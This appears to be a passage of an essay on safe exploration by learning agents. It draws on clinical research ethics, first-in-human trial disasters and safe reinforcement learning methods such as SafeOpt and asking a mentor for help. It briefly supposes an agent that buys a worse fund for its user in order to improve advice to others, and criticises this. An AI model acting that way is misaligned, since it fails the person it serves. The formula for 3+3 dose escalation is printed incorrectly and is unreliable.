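Chance that it is hot and A is better: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.41

Chance that A is better, given that it is hot: 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82

When the averaged agent hears that Beijing is hot, it becomes 82% confident in A, because the news makes the first expert look more reliable about everything. Neither expert would change a prescription for that reason. A learning agent that blends several models of the world into one forecast averages this way all the time. This is often a sensible way to predict, but a blended belief of 50% does not show that qualified people disagree.

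The decision is harder in fields where an agent may come to know more than the human experts it would consult. If none of them recommends an action, that may only be because they haven't learned enough yet. People could decide, based on the agent's record, to count it as one of the experts. But it would still be unwise to let the agent proposing an experiment be the only expert in favour of it.

### The case against equipoise

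Hellman and Hellman (1991) are the best-known critics of randomisation from the patient's side. Their objection starts from the norms of ordinary care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who chose her patients' treatments by flipping a coin would be guilty of malpractice, whereas an investigator who does so wins awards. Suppose your doctor thinks A is 70% likely to be better for you. If she lets chance decide, she withholds the judgment you came to her for. She has no reason to give you B just because another doctor would have chosen it. Gifford (2007) adds that even when experts disagree about patients in general, the answer for a particular patient can be clear. For example, a patient with reduced liver function may be at greater risk from a drug that the liver has to break down.

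London's test addresses the second point because it depends on what experts would recommend for the particular patient, and a trial can exclude people for whom one arm is clearly worse. The reply to the first point is weaker. London argues that without the trial, patients will keep receiving A or B depending on which doctor they see, and nobody will find out which is better. That is a good reason for a health system to run trials, but a less convincing one for a doctor with a definite opinion to give her patient. She can probably make up for this only by sharing her opinion and letting the patient choose.

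This objection applies most strongly to agents that act for one person. Suppose a financial assistant estimates that fund A is better for its user but buys fund B because the result will improve its advice to other users. It has failed its user in the way the Hellmans describe. The objection applies less to a system that times traffic lights, because it doesn't act for a single client.

Miller and Brody criticize clinical equipoise from the opposite direction. They argue that research is not therapy, so it should not be judged by a doctor's duty to a patient. Jansen (2024), in *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise*, quotes their advice to "jettison clinical equipoise" and reports that most research ethicists have now rejected the principle. Their best evidence is that equipoise cannot explain much of the research that is already accepted. Healthy volunteers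 in phase 1 trials take a new drug with essentially no prospect of medical benefit, and investigators in later trials draw extra blood only for research. Jansen adds that, according to the critics, equipoise would forbid trials of promising but unproven treatments for depression.

Treating research as a form of care can also mislead the people who take part. Many of them mistakenly believe they are receiving ordinary treatment, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Jansen notes that investigators have an incentive not to correct this belief, because correcting it makes recruitment slower and more expensive. Miller and Brody would ask instead whether the study exploits anyone, limits net risk and has the participants' consent.

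A net risk is a risk that is not justified by its possible benefits to the person who bears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds, and agents can impose all of them. An absolute net risk is one whose possible benefits to that person are too small to make up for it, as when a warehouse robot brakes late near a worker only to measure its stopping distance. A risk is a relative net risk if the action is worth taking but a better one was available. An indirect net risk comes from weakening some other protection, as when an agent switches off an alarm to see how often it was needed. Most deliberate exploration imposes relative net risk, because the agent passes over the action it currently rates highest in order to learn. Miller and Brody's approach therefore describes what a learning agent does more accurately than equipoise does, since they accept that some people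 will bear risks for the benefit of others and then ask how much risk is acceptable.

Defenders of equipoise have responded by changing how they justify it. London now derives it from a general duty of social institutions to treat people as free and equal, rather than from the doctor's role, partly because many researchers are not doctors. That makes the principle easier to apply to machines, since few of them have patients. Jansen treats equipoise as a rule against exploitation, drawing on Fried's remark that it seems unfair to burden "some who do not share fully in the benefits". Participants give up nothing by joining a trial that is in equipoise. Jansen would allow a trial without equipoise only if the participants share the aims of the research and join for altruistic reasons, knowing that they may not benefit.

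Jansen's rule adapts well to learning agents. An agent may explore an action on a person if competent experts would choose it for that person's own benefit, or if the person agrees and understands that the risk is for the sake of others. But the rule sets no limit on the size of the risk, and it gives little protection to people who haven't been asked.

### Equal expectations and a 1% chance of ruin

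Equipoise is a comparison of how good the arms are overall, and two arms can be equally good even when only one of them can cause a catastrophe. Suppose arm A always yields 1. Arm B yields 2 with probability 0.99 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01, for a loss of 98. Both arms have an expected value of 1.

Expected value of A: 1

Expected value of B: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 98 = 1

An investigator who judges by expected value is indifferent between them, so Fried's condition is met. Clinical equipoise could hold too, if some experts preferred the steady return and others the higher one. If ruin were a hundred times worse, a loss of 9,800, and B's good outcome rose from 2 to 100, B's expected value would be 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 9,800, which is still 1. A test that requires only balanced expectations therefore places no limit on the size of the catastrophe, because a large enough gain can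 offset any loss.

Repetition makes this worse for an agent with one continuing history. If it chooses between the two arms by tossing a fair coin at each of 200 steps, its chance of ruin is about 63%. It also gets no warning from its own results. There is a 61% chance that the first 50 tries of arm B all go well, and an agent that has seen only those tries will conclude that B is twice as good as A.

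If ruin ends everything, the loss should include all the future rewards that the agent can no longer earn. Including them raises the prize needed to outweigh the loss, but a large enough prize would still outweigh it.

The agent needs a second condition: the probability of ruin over the whole experiment must stay below some ceiling, however large the possible reward. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the agent may not try arm B even once. It could use an arm with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per use about 100 times. The ceiling has to cover the whole experiment because a limit on each step would let the total risk keep growing.

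Ratios have the same weakness as differences. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* proposes that ethics committees compare a study's risks with its social value by a literal ratio of expected health effects. This is clearer than relying on intuition and may work well for ordinary trials. But a study that will certainly save ten people and has a 1% chance of killing 100 has the same ratio, ten lives saved per expected death, as a study that will certainly save ten million people and has a 1% chance of killing 100 million. Many people who would approve the first would want a further reason to approve the second.

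Research ethics has not settled on a maximum acceptable risk. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, report that regulations around the world set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, although most review committees consider some risks too high even for them. A common defence of refusing such studies is that they could damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find this inadequate because it depends on the public finding out and gives no reason to think that the risk itself is a problem. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* leaves open how to determine a maximum and who should do it.

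The rules are stricter for people who cannot consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary review in the United States can approve research on children only if it might benefit them directly or if its risk is at most slightly more than minimal. Any other research on children must go to an expert panel and a high government official. For an agent that works among the public, these rules are a better model than those for adult volunteers, because most of the people it could harm have not consented.

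### People who never agreed

Most clinical trials can seriously harm only the people who join them, but infection studies can also harm others. In 2016, researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus in the hope of finding a vaccine. The volunteers could have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquito bites to others who had not consented. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who later wrote *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* (2018), served on the expert panel that assessed the proposal. According to the Hastings Center's summary, the panel concluded that such a study might be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders, but was not justifiable at that time. Other researchers were already planning field trials of vaccines, and it was unclear whether deliberate infection would speed up a vaccine enough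 to justify the risk.

The panel was applying the test of social value, and the same reasoning applies to agents. If a safer source will soon provide much of the information, an experiment only provides that information sooner, which may not justify risking other people's health.

Existing rules give bystanders little protection. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the US federal regulations mention minimising risks only to research subjects, and that some writers therefore doubt whether ethics committees should consider anyone else. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US standards set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and do not require their consent. The same work cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of participants and bystanders. Seema Shah told UW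 Medicine, for *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, that no one is held responsible for protecting bystanders.

Shah and colleagues want funding agencies to watch for two warning signs: a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and a contentious risk combined with a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. A delivery robot that learns on a crowded pavement could pose the first kind of risk. Shah also describes precautions for infection studies, such as keeping volunteers in hotel rooms while they are infectious, or running the study where the mosquitoes that carry the disease don't live. A rough equivalent for an agent would be to explore where its mistakes cannot spread.

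In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) applied the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, to learning systems that experiment on their users autonomously. The principles are respect for persons, which they interpret as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising the risk to users; and justice, or distributing the risk fairly. They considered this urgent because developers were already trying these techniques on a massive scale, and because the techniques could affect infrastructure such as transport and healthcare. They also warned that such systems resist some common mitigations.

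Companies may not think of this as research on people. The *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argued that tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans too, because they systematically vary what users experience. It included automated exploration in this. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), argues that such large-scale experiments are often invisible to the people in them. People who don't know about an experiment can't consent to it or withdraw from it.

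Telling people about an experiment helps, but when an agent picks its own experiments, nobody can describe the next one in advance. Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because the protocol describes what may happen to volunteers, so they can agree to it. An agent's users could still agree to limits, such as a list of permitted actions and a maximum loss. Their consent would then cover whatever the agent does within those limits, but it would be worth little if the agent could exceed them.

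Bystanders cannot agree to the experiment. A fair minimum might be that an exploring car must never expose pedestrians to more danger than a careful human driver would, however useful the learning. This is stricter than comparing total benefits with total harms, but it protects people who had no say.

### When not experimenting does harm

Refusing to experiment also harms people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that about 70% of the medicines doctors give to children have never been tested in children, even for basic safety and efficacy. A ban on all research on people who cannot consent would leave paediatricians guessing, and some of their guesses would do harm that a trial could have prevented.

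People may also object more to an experiment that compares two policies than to either policy. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director had it put on posters in every treatment room, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare providers showed the same pattern as laypeople.

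A randomised comparison seems even less objectionable in another scenario, where patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free and each doctor always prescribes the same one of two approved drugs. Chance already decides which drug a patient gets. Participants still rated the comparison lower than an untested policy, although the difference was much smaller, and just short of statistical significance, when Meyer and colleagues repeated the study on another survey platform. In the four experiments whose comments they analysed, 18% of participants who judged a comparison complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who judged an untested policy, even though nobody had asked those patients either.

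*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation for many of these results, which is that people object to a test when they object to either of the options in it. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a test of a dairy dessert against a peanut one, even if nobody objects to testing itself. The study's scenario about autonomous vehicles fits this explanation. About 12% of participants objected to one design policy, 19% to the other and 28% to a test of both, slightly less than the sum of the first two figures.

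Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test, so that they could compare each person's rating of the test with their rating of the policy they liked less. In four of five scenarios, the test still scored lower on average than the less-liked policy. In the fifth, on autonomous vehicles, the test scored higher, at 3.62 against 3.31. Later work has not settled how general the effect is. Mazar and colleagues replicated it directly but concluded from six modified versions that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that those versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared. Aversion to experiments is probably real in some medical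 settings, but the evidence for it is weak in the autonomous vehicle scenario, which is the closest of the five to a learning machine.

Whatever its cause, this kind of disapproval can lead institutions to worse decisions. Norwegian government agencies reported in *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* that they find it easier to introduce a programme of uncertain value on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers can evaluate it. Meyer and colleagues describe a Pearson Education test that drew public criticism for showing encouraging messages to only some students. The students who received no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had avoided the controversy by showing the messages to everyone, it might have made its software worse without knowing.

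The same applies to a company that switches all its users to a new version of an agent overnight. It exposes everyone to the unknown effects of the new version and keeps no comparison group that might reveal them. Anyone who accepts such a switch should not object to trying the new version on half the users merely because the company calls it an experiment.

This argument applies only to choices between options that people would accept anyway. Meyer and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of policies that their participants found appropriate, and in each scenario somebody was going to impose one of them. An exploring agent often compares its usual routine with an action that nobody would have ordered. If it refrains, people get the routine, so the harm of not experimenting depends on how bad the routine is. It may be very bad for a child whose illness has no tested treatment, but an agent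 that runs a city's power grid already has a routine that keeps the lights on.

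## Making the first exposures small

Once an experiment is approved, the next decision is how much to risk on the first try. Researchers testing a new drug start with a dose that should do very little, give it to one person before the others, and raise the dose only as results come in. This limits how many people a bad drug can hurt before anyone notices, but it does not prove that the drug is safe. Regulators tightened the method after it failed in two trials.

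### The starting dose

To choose a drug's first human dose, researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, called the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level). They convert it into a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor. Partly using tests with human cells, they can also estimate the smallest dose that should have any biological effect in a person, called the MABEL (minimal anticipated biological effect level). The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) lets a sponsor start from either figure, depending on how uncertain the evidence is, but a healthy volunteer's first dose should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect. The safety factor should also account for any irreversible or long-lasting effects.

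A 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells, showed the weakness of relying on animal tests. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The first human dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times lower.

On 13 March 2006, a research company in London gave that dose to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, starting the infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

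At that spacing, the sixth infusion began 50 minutes after the first, so the staff had treated most of the men before the earliest headache. The investigators had been far more careful about raising the dose. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that they planned to watch each group for at least 14 days before moving to the next dose. The Society recommended a "proper interval" between people too, long enough for problems to emerge. If the staff had waited a day after treating the first man, the drug would have injured one man instead of six.

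In a letter to the ethics committee, an immunologist had described the risk of this kind of immune reaction as low but not zero, and had promised close monitoring. Monitoring protects the next person only if the results arrive before that person's dose, but the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results were not available while the men were getting worse.

### Raising the dose

In cancer trials, the first people to take a drug are usually patients who may benefit from it, and some toxicity is acceptable. Investigators traditionally raise the dose using the 3+3 rule. They treat three patients at one dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of those three reacts. If two or more patients react at a dose, the investigators stop raising it and normally recommend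 the next lower dose.

If p is the true probability of a serious reaction at some dose, the rule lets the trial go higher with this probability:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

A trial has a 91% chance of moving past a dose that harms 10% of patients to a more toxic one. At a dose that harms 30%, the chance is still 49%. Six patients are too few to tell these two doses apart reliably.

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990, uses the results from every dose together. The investigators choose a target, say a 25% chance of serious toxicity, and guess the risk at each dose, such as 5%, 10%, 25% and 40%. A simple model links these guesses, for example by raising all of them to the same power, so a reaction at one dose changes the estimates for all of them. Each patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. The first patient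 would get the third dose, although many trials start lower as a precaution. If early patients react badly and the fitted power falls from 1 to 0.6, the four estimates become 17%, 25%, 44% and 58%, and the next patient gets the second dose.

Both methods find the limit by exceeding it. A 3+3 trial stops only after at least two patients have had serious reactions, unless it reaches the highest planned dose first. The European Medicines Agency considers the search for a maximum tolerated dose inappropriate in healthy volunteers. Such a search is also a poor model for an agent that might meet a trap, because an agent that keeps taking larger risks until something goes badly wrong will discover the trap only after entering it.

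### The second disaster

BIA 10-2474 was a candidate painkiller that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. By January 2016, investigators in Rennes, France, had given it to 84 healthy volunteers. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) records single doses of up to 100 mg and repeated doses of up to 20 mg a day for ten days, with no severe adverse events. The next group took 50 mg a day. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016) report in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* that six participants had serious adverse events after five or six daily doses, and one of them died.

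Animal data had suggested that the drug would completely block the enzyme FAAH at between 10 and 40 mg. In the volunteers, 5 mg was almost enough, according to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), from an inquiry set up by the French medicines regulator, ANSM. Larger doses could add little to the intended effect but could still act on other parts of the body. The committee also found the drug unusually unselective. It blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug.

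Experience with similar drugs was misleading too. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. Regulators later concluded that the toxicity was specific to BIA 10-2474.

*Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* lists six faults in the trial, including the interval between doses and the availability of results, and finds that they reinforce the recommendations the Royal Statistical Society made after the TGN1412 disaster. Eddleston, Cohen and Webb (2016), in *Implications of the BIA‐102474‐101 study*, report that critics also complained that the investigators had not dosed people in sequence. European guidance had recommended sequential dosing for high-risk compounds since TGN1412.

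Under the 2017 revision of that guidance, one person in each group should take a single dose of the drug first, and staff should wait and review the data before treating the rest, unless the sponsor can justify an exception. The sponsor must also state in advance the largest permitted dose increase between groups and a maximum exposure. In setting that maximum, the sponsor should consider the exposure at which the drug fully blocks its target. This rule would have given reviewers a reason to stop well short of 50 mg of BIA 10-2474.

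The harm in Rennes took five days of dosing to appear, so waiting a day after the first dose would not have revealed it. To protect the other volunteers, the first would have had to finish most of the course before they started. The guideline gives the example of a trial that moves to the next dose after 48 hours of safety data, and then a significant event occurs on day seven. The guideline calls for investigators to review the data from all earlier groups again before each increase. This catches a late harm eventually, but perhaps not before the next group is exposed.

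### Simulators, records and silent running

An agent can go through similar stages before it affects anyone. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out six steps. The designers first check that the agent's states, actions and rewards describe the real clinical decision. They then check whether past records can support a comparison between treatments, use those records to estimate how well the agent would have done, and stress-test that estimate. They try the agent in live care only after these steps, and they keep monitoring it after launch. Zhao argues that more evidence should be required when the agent's actions are more immediate and irreversible.

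Few systems reach the later stages of testing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies in which agents learned from past records. Three studies had tested the agent prospectively in people, two had tested it in a simulator, and the other 45 had relied on the records alone.

Records can mislead because doctors had reasons for choosing each treatment. If the sickest patients get the strongest treatment, it can look harmful when it is not. An agent may also recommend a rare action because the few patients who received it happened to do well, and Zhao warns that the data give the least support in those cases.

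Hospital records are irregular, so researchers often average them into fixed blocks of time before training an agent. Of the 50 studies, 43 had used data processed into regular intervals. Frost and colleagues measured the problem this causes in a simulated clinical trial of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. A simulated clinician adjusted the patients' insulin at irregular times. Some agents then learned from the records with their original timings, and others learned from averaged versions.

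In a simulator, agents trained on records averaged over four-hour blocks did worse than the clinician they had learned from. The usual check on past records did not reveal this, and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the agents achieved. Averaging can reverse cause and effect. A nurse may raise a patient's insulin because the patient's glucose has spiked, but if both events fall in the same block, the averaged record can make the spike look like a result of the insulin. In real intensive-care data, this happened to more than 70% of such pairs. The check failed because it used the same distorted records as the training. Agents trained on the original timings beat the clinician, and the check was fairly accurate for them. The simulator spaced decisions at random, which hospitals don't do, so the size of the effect may differ in real care.

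The next stage, silent running, has no close equivalent in drug testing. The agent receives live data and logs what it would do, while people still make the decisions. This does almost no harm and will reveal whether the agent keeps recommending something forbidden. But it provides outcomes only for the actions people took. If the agent agrees with the doctors in 95% of cases, silent running gives no direct evidence of how the agent's choices would have turned out in the other 5%, the only cases where using the agent would change the decision.

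Eventually the agent has to act. Zhao recommends limited decision support before a controlled trial, with clear rules for when clinicians can override the agent. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people analyse the data from one deployment and revise the algorithm before the next. This resembles dosing in groups, as long as the next deployment starts only after the analysis is finished.

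### Expanding from a known safe set

Researchers in machine learning have also worked on the live stage itself. One of the best-known methods is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published in 2015 and tried on problems that included choosing settings for spinal cord stimulation. The agent adjusts a setting, such as the strength of a current, and each test returns a noisy score that must never fall below a threshold. It starts with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It also needs a limit, L, on how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. It then repeats four steps:

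1. For every setting, use the results so far to calculate a range that very probably contains the true score. The range is narrow near settings the agent has tested and wide elsewhere.
2. Certify a new setting as safe if, for some setting already certified, (lower end of its range) − L × (distance to the new setting) is still at or above the threshold.
3. Among the certified settings, pick out those that might be the best and those whose results might allow new settings to be certified.
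4. Test whichever of these has the widest range.

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 3, and the agent knows that setting 2 is safe. It tests setting 2 and finds that the score lies between 3 and 5. The score one unit away is therefore at least 3 − 3 × 1 = 0, which certifies every setting from 1 to 3. The agent then tests setting 3 and finds that the score there lies between 1.5 and 2.5, which certifies settings up to 3.5. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold, much as the European guideline recommends smaller dose increases where a drug's effects rise steeply.

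If the assumptions hold, with high probability every test stays above the threshold, and the agent ends up close to the best setting it can safely reach. This may not be the best setting overall, because SafeOpt never reaches a better one that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

The guarantee depends on L and on other assumptions about how smooth the score is, and someone has to supply these before the agent explores. If L is set too high, the agent certifies few new settings, and if it is set too low, the agent may certify a dangerous one. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that practical versions of such algorithms typically replace the theoretical ranges with rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantee.

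### Keeping a way back

An agent that moves through an environment can also enter a place that is harmless in itself but impossible to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel addressed this problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Before their agent follows an exploration plan, it uses its beliefs about how the environment might work to check that, from wherever the plan is likely to leave it, some policy would return it home with at least a chosen probability. Among the plans that pass, it picks the one from which it is likely to learn the most. Finding the best such plan is computationally intractable, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe plans. One of their tests used Martian terrain, where a rover can drive down a slope that it cannot climb back up.

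This directly addresses traps for the agent. It protects other people only if the designer includes them in the description of the environment, so that an agent no longer counts as able to return home after leaking a confidential file.

### Limits on average harm

A more common approach adds a cost to the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, the agent solves this problem:

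maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A limit on expected damage is useful for harms that are frequent and small, such as wear on a machine. For disasters, it has the same weakness as comparing expected values. Suppose the limit is 1 unit of damage per day. A delivery robot that does 1 unit of damage every day meets it. So does a robot that normally does no damage but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing 10,000 units. Over ten years, the second robot has about a 31% chance of causing that disaster, even though it always meets the limit.

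Some later methods limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead. For the worst 1% of days, that average is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second, so a limit between those values allows the first and rules out the second. A designer can also set the cost at 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of disaster. But in either case the agent has to know that the probability is 1 in 10,000, and a robot that has worked for a year without an accident has no evidence of this in its own records. Many of these methods also enforce the limit only on the finished policy, so the agent can exceed it while learning.

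Zhao reaches a similar conclusion for medicine. When a rare violation would be severe, a limit on expected cost may not be enough, and the system may also need blocks on particular actions and a clinician with the authority to intervene. Zhao also advises against expressing absolute prohibitions only as large penalties, because an agent that maximises reward may accept the penalty to gain other rewards.

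### How many harmless runs are enough

If an action does harm with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the risk:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an action does no harm in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its risk of harm per run is below about 3/n. After 100 harmless runs, the risk could still be about 3%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none does harm, and about 47,000 if one does.

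For the 84 volunteers who took BIA 10-2474 without severe harm, the bound is about 3.6%. That is optimistic, because it treats all their doses as one treatment. None of the 84 had taken 50 mg every day, the dose that caused the severe harm, so n was zero for that dose.

Serious harm is rare in phase 1 drug trials. Peck, Holstein and van der Graaf (2022), in *BIA 10-2474*, cite an estimate that 0.05% of healthy volunteers have worrying serious adverse events. By the rule of three, showing that a particular drug is no worse than that would take 6,000 people with no such event, but a phase 1 trial has at most about 100. Small first trials detect common harms and leave rare ones to be found later, when many more people are taking the drug.

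Evidence of harm can accumulate much faster. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men who received the drug fell ill and neither of the two on placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that a standard test gives this result a probability of 0.036 if the drug had no effect, which on its own would be only moderately convincing. Nobody doubted the cause, because people given a placebo almost never fall ill like this and the men did so very soon after their infusions. An agent's designers should likewise be willing to act on a single bad result if they understand how it happened.

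By the rule of three, ruling out a 1 in 10,000 risk of irreversible harm takes 30,000 harmless trials. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, running that many trials would have a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once. Nobody should run that test on a live system whose loss would be permanent. Repeated use requires even more trials. If an agent will take an action 1,000 times and must keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the risk per use must be below 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million harmless trials to show.

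A simulator can supply the many runs needed, but 30 million runs without harm bound the risk only inside the simulator. If the simulator omits the link between a test copy and the live database, every run will omit it. Live trials can also all miss the same hazard. If 30,000 runs take place on one network, in the same month and with the same settings, they may reveal little more about unusual conditions than a few hundred runs would.

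This is why physical limits and restricted permissions are often better evidence than a long clean record. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete a database, its designers can confirm this by checking the permissions and don't need 30,000 runs to show that the agent won't delete it.

### Actions without an order

Starting small assumes that someone can tell which actions are small. A lower dose of a drug is usually weaker, and some of an agent's actions can be scaled down in a similar way. It can send five invoices before it sends 500, or drive at walking pace before it drives at full speed. SafeOpt relies on this because it needs a way to measure the distance between actions, and it needs nearby actions to have similar results.

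Many actions cannot be tried in small amounts first. The commands to list a storage volume and to delete it may differ by one word, with no intermediate commands between them. Revealing a secret to one stranger may be as bad as publishing it to everyone. The designer can instead restrict what the action applies to, for instance by letting the agent delete only copies, or have the agent ask a mentor. Neither is a smaller amount of the same action, so success with the restricted version gives limited evidence about the full one.

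Even with drugs, a smaller exposure is not always safer. The Royal Statistical Society warned that a lower dose of a biological drug may have a different effect from a higher one, and may even be more potent. In Rennes, a single 100 mg dose had seemed safe, but 50 mg taken daily killed someone, so the danger depended on repetition as well as dose size. Scale can also change the effects of an agent's actions. A trading program that starts with $1,000 can learn whether its predictions are accurate, but not what happens when its orders are large enough to move the market.

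Delayed harm causes trouble even when the order of exposures is clear. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in animals at 100 times the human dose. Attarwala reports that a pilot study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail, and the investigators stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients then developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the failure of the animal tests to a transporter found only in humans, but woodchucks that later took the drug also became ill from the 12th week, so the length of the tests probably mattered as well as the choice of species.

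An agent that expands its activities because early results look good can quickly expose many people to a delayed harm. Suppose it starts with one user and doubles the number every week, and a harm takes 13 weeks to appear. By the time the first user is visibly harmed, 8,192 people have been exposed. Waiting 13 weeks before each doubling would limit that number to one or two, but the agent would then need more than three years to reach 8,192 users. SafeOpt would not prevent this harm, because it certifies each new setting using scores that arrive right after a test, and those scores would all look good.

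Before the agent starts, designers have to estimate the longest plausible delay between exposure and visible harm, using what they know about how the harm would come about. If they can't, they can cap the total number of people exposed until enough time has passed for harm to appear, however good the early results look.

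## Learning from a supervisor instead of by trial

Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a storage volume, have no smaller version that an agent could try first. But a mentor often already knows about the danger, and the agent can ask. The hard part is deciding when to ask, because asking before every step saves nobody any work, and an agent that asks too rarely will eventually guess about something that matters.

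### When the agent asks

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for learning from a mentor and prove that it works under certain assumptions. At each step the agent sees the current state as a list of n numbers and may ask the mentor to show what they would do there. The agent learns only from these answers, because it never sees its rewards. The environment never resets and may contain traps.

The agent also has a predictor, which uses past answers to guess what the mentor would do. At each step it follows this procedure:

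1. Get the predicted action for the current state.
2. Among the stored answers, find the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor shows, and store the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.
5. On a small random share of steps, ask as well, and use the answer to improve the predictor.

Suppose an agent has watched an engineer restart a server a hundred times, and its predictor now proposes deleting the server's data. The situation is familiar, but the agent has no example of the engineer deleting anything in a similar situation, so it asks for help.

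An answer for one state is useful in another only if similar states call for similar treatment. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in state s and borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state, s′. The assumption is that this changes its chance of avoiding catastrophe by a limited amount:

|chance with the mentor's action for s − chance with the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × (distance from s to s′)

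L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know. If L is 1 and the states are 0.001 apart, borrowing the action adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a similar 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the list of numbers placed the two spots far apart.

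Local generalisation is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent whose requests for help become rare can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof uses states described by one number between 0 and 1. For example, that range might be divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and no pattern links the sections. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. It then makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

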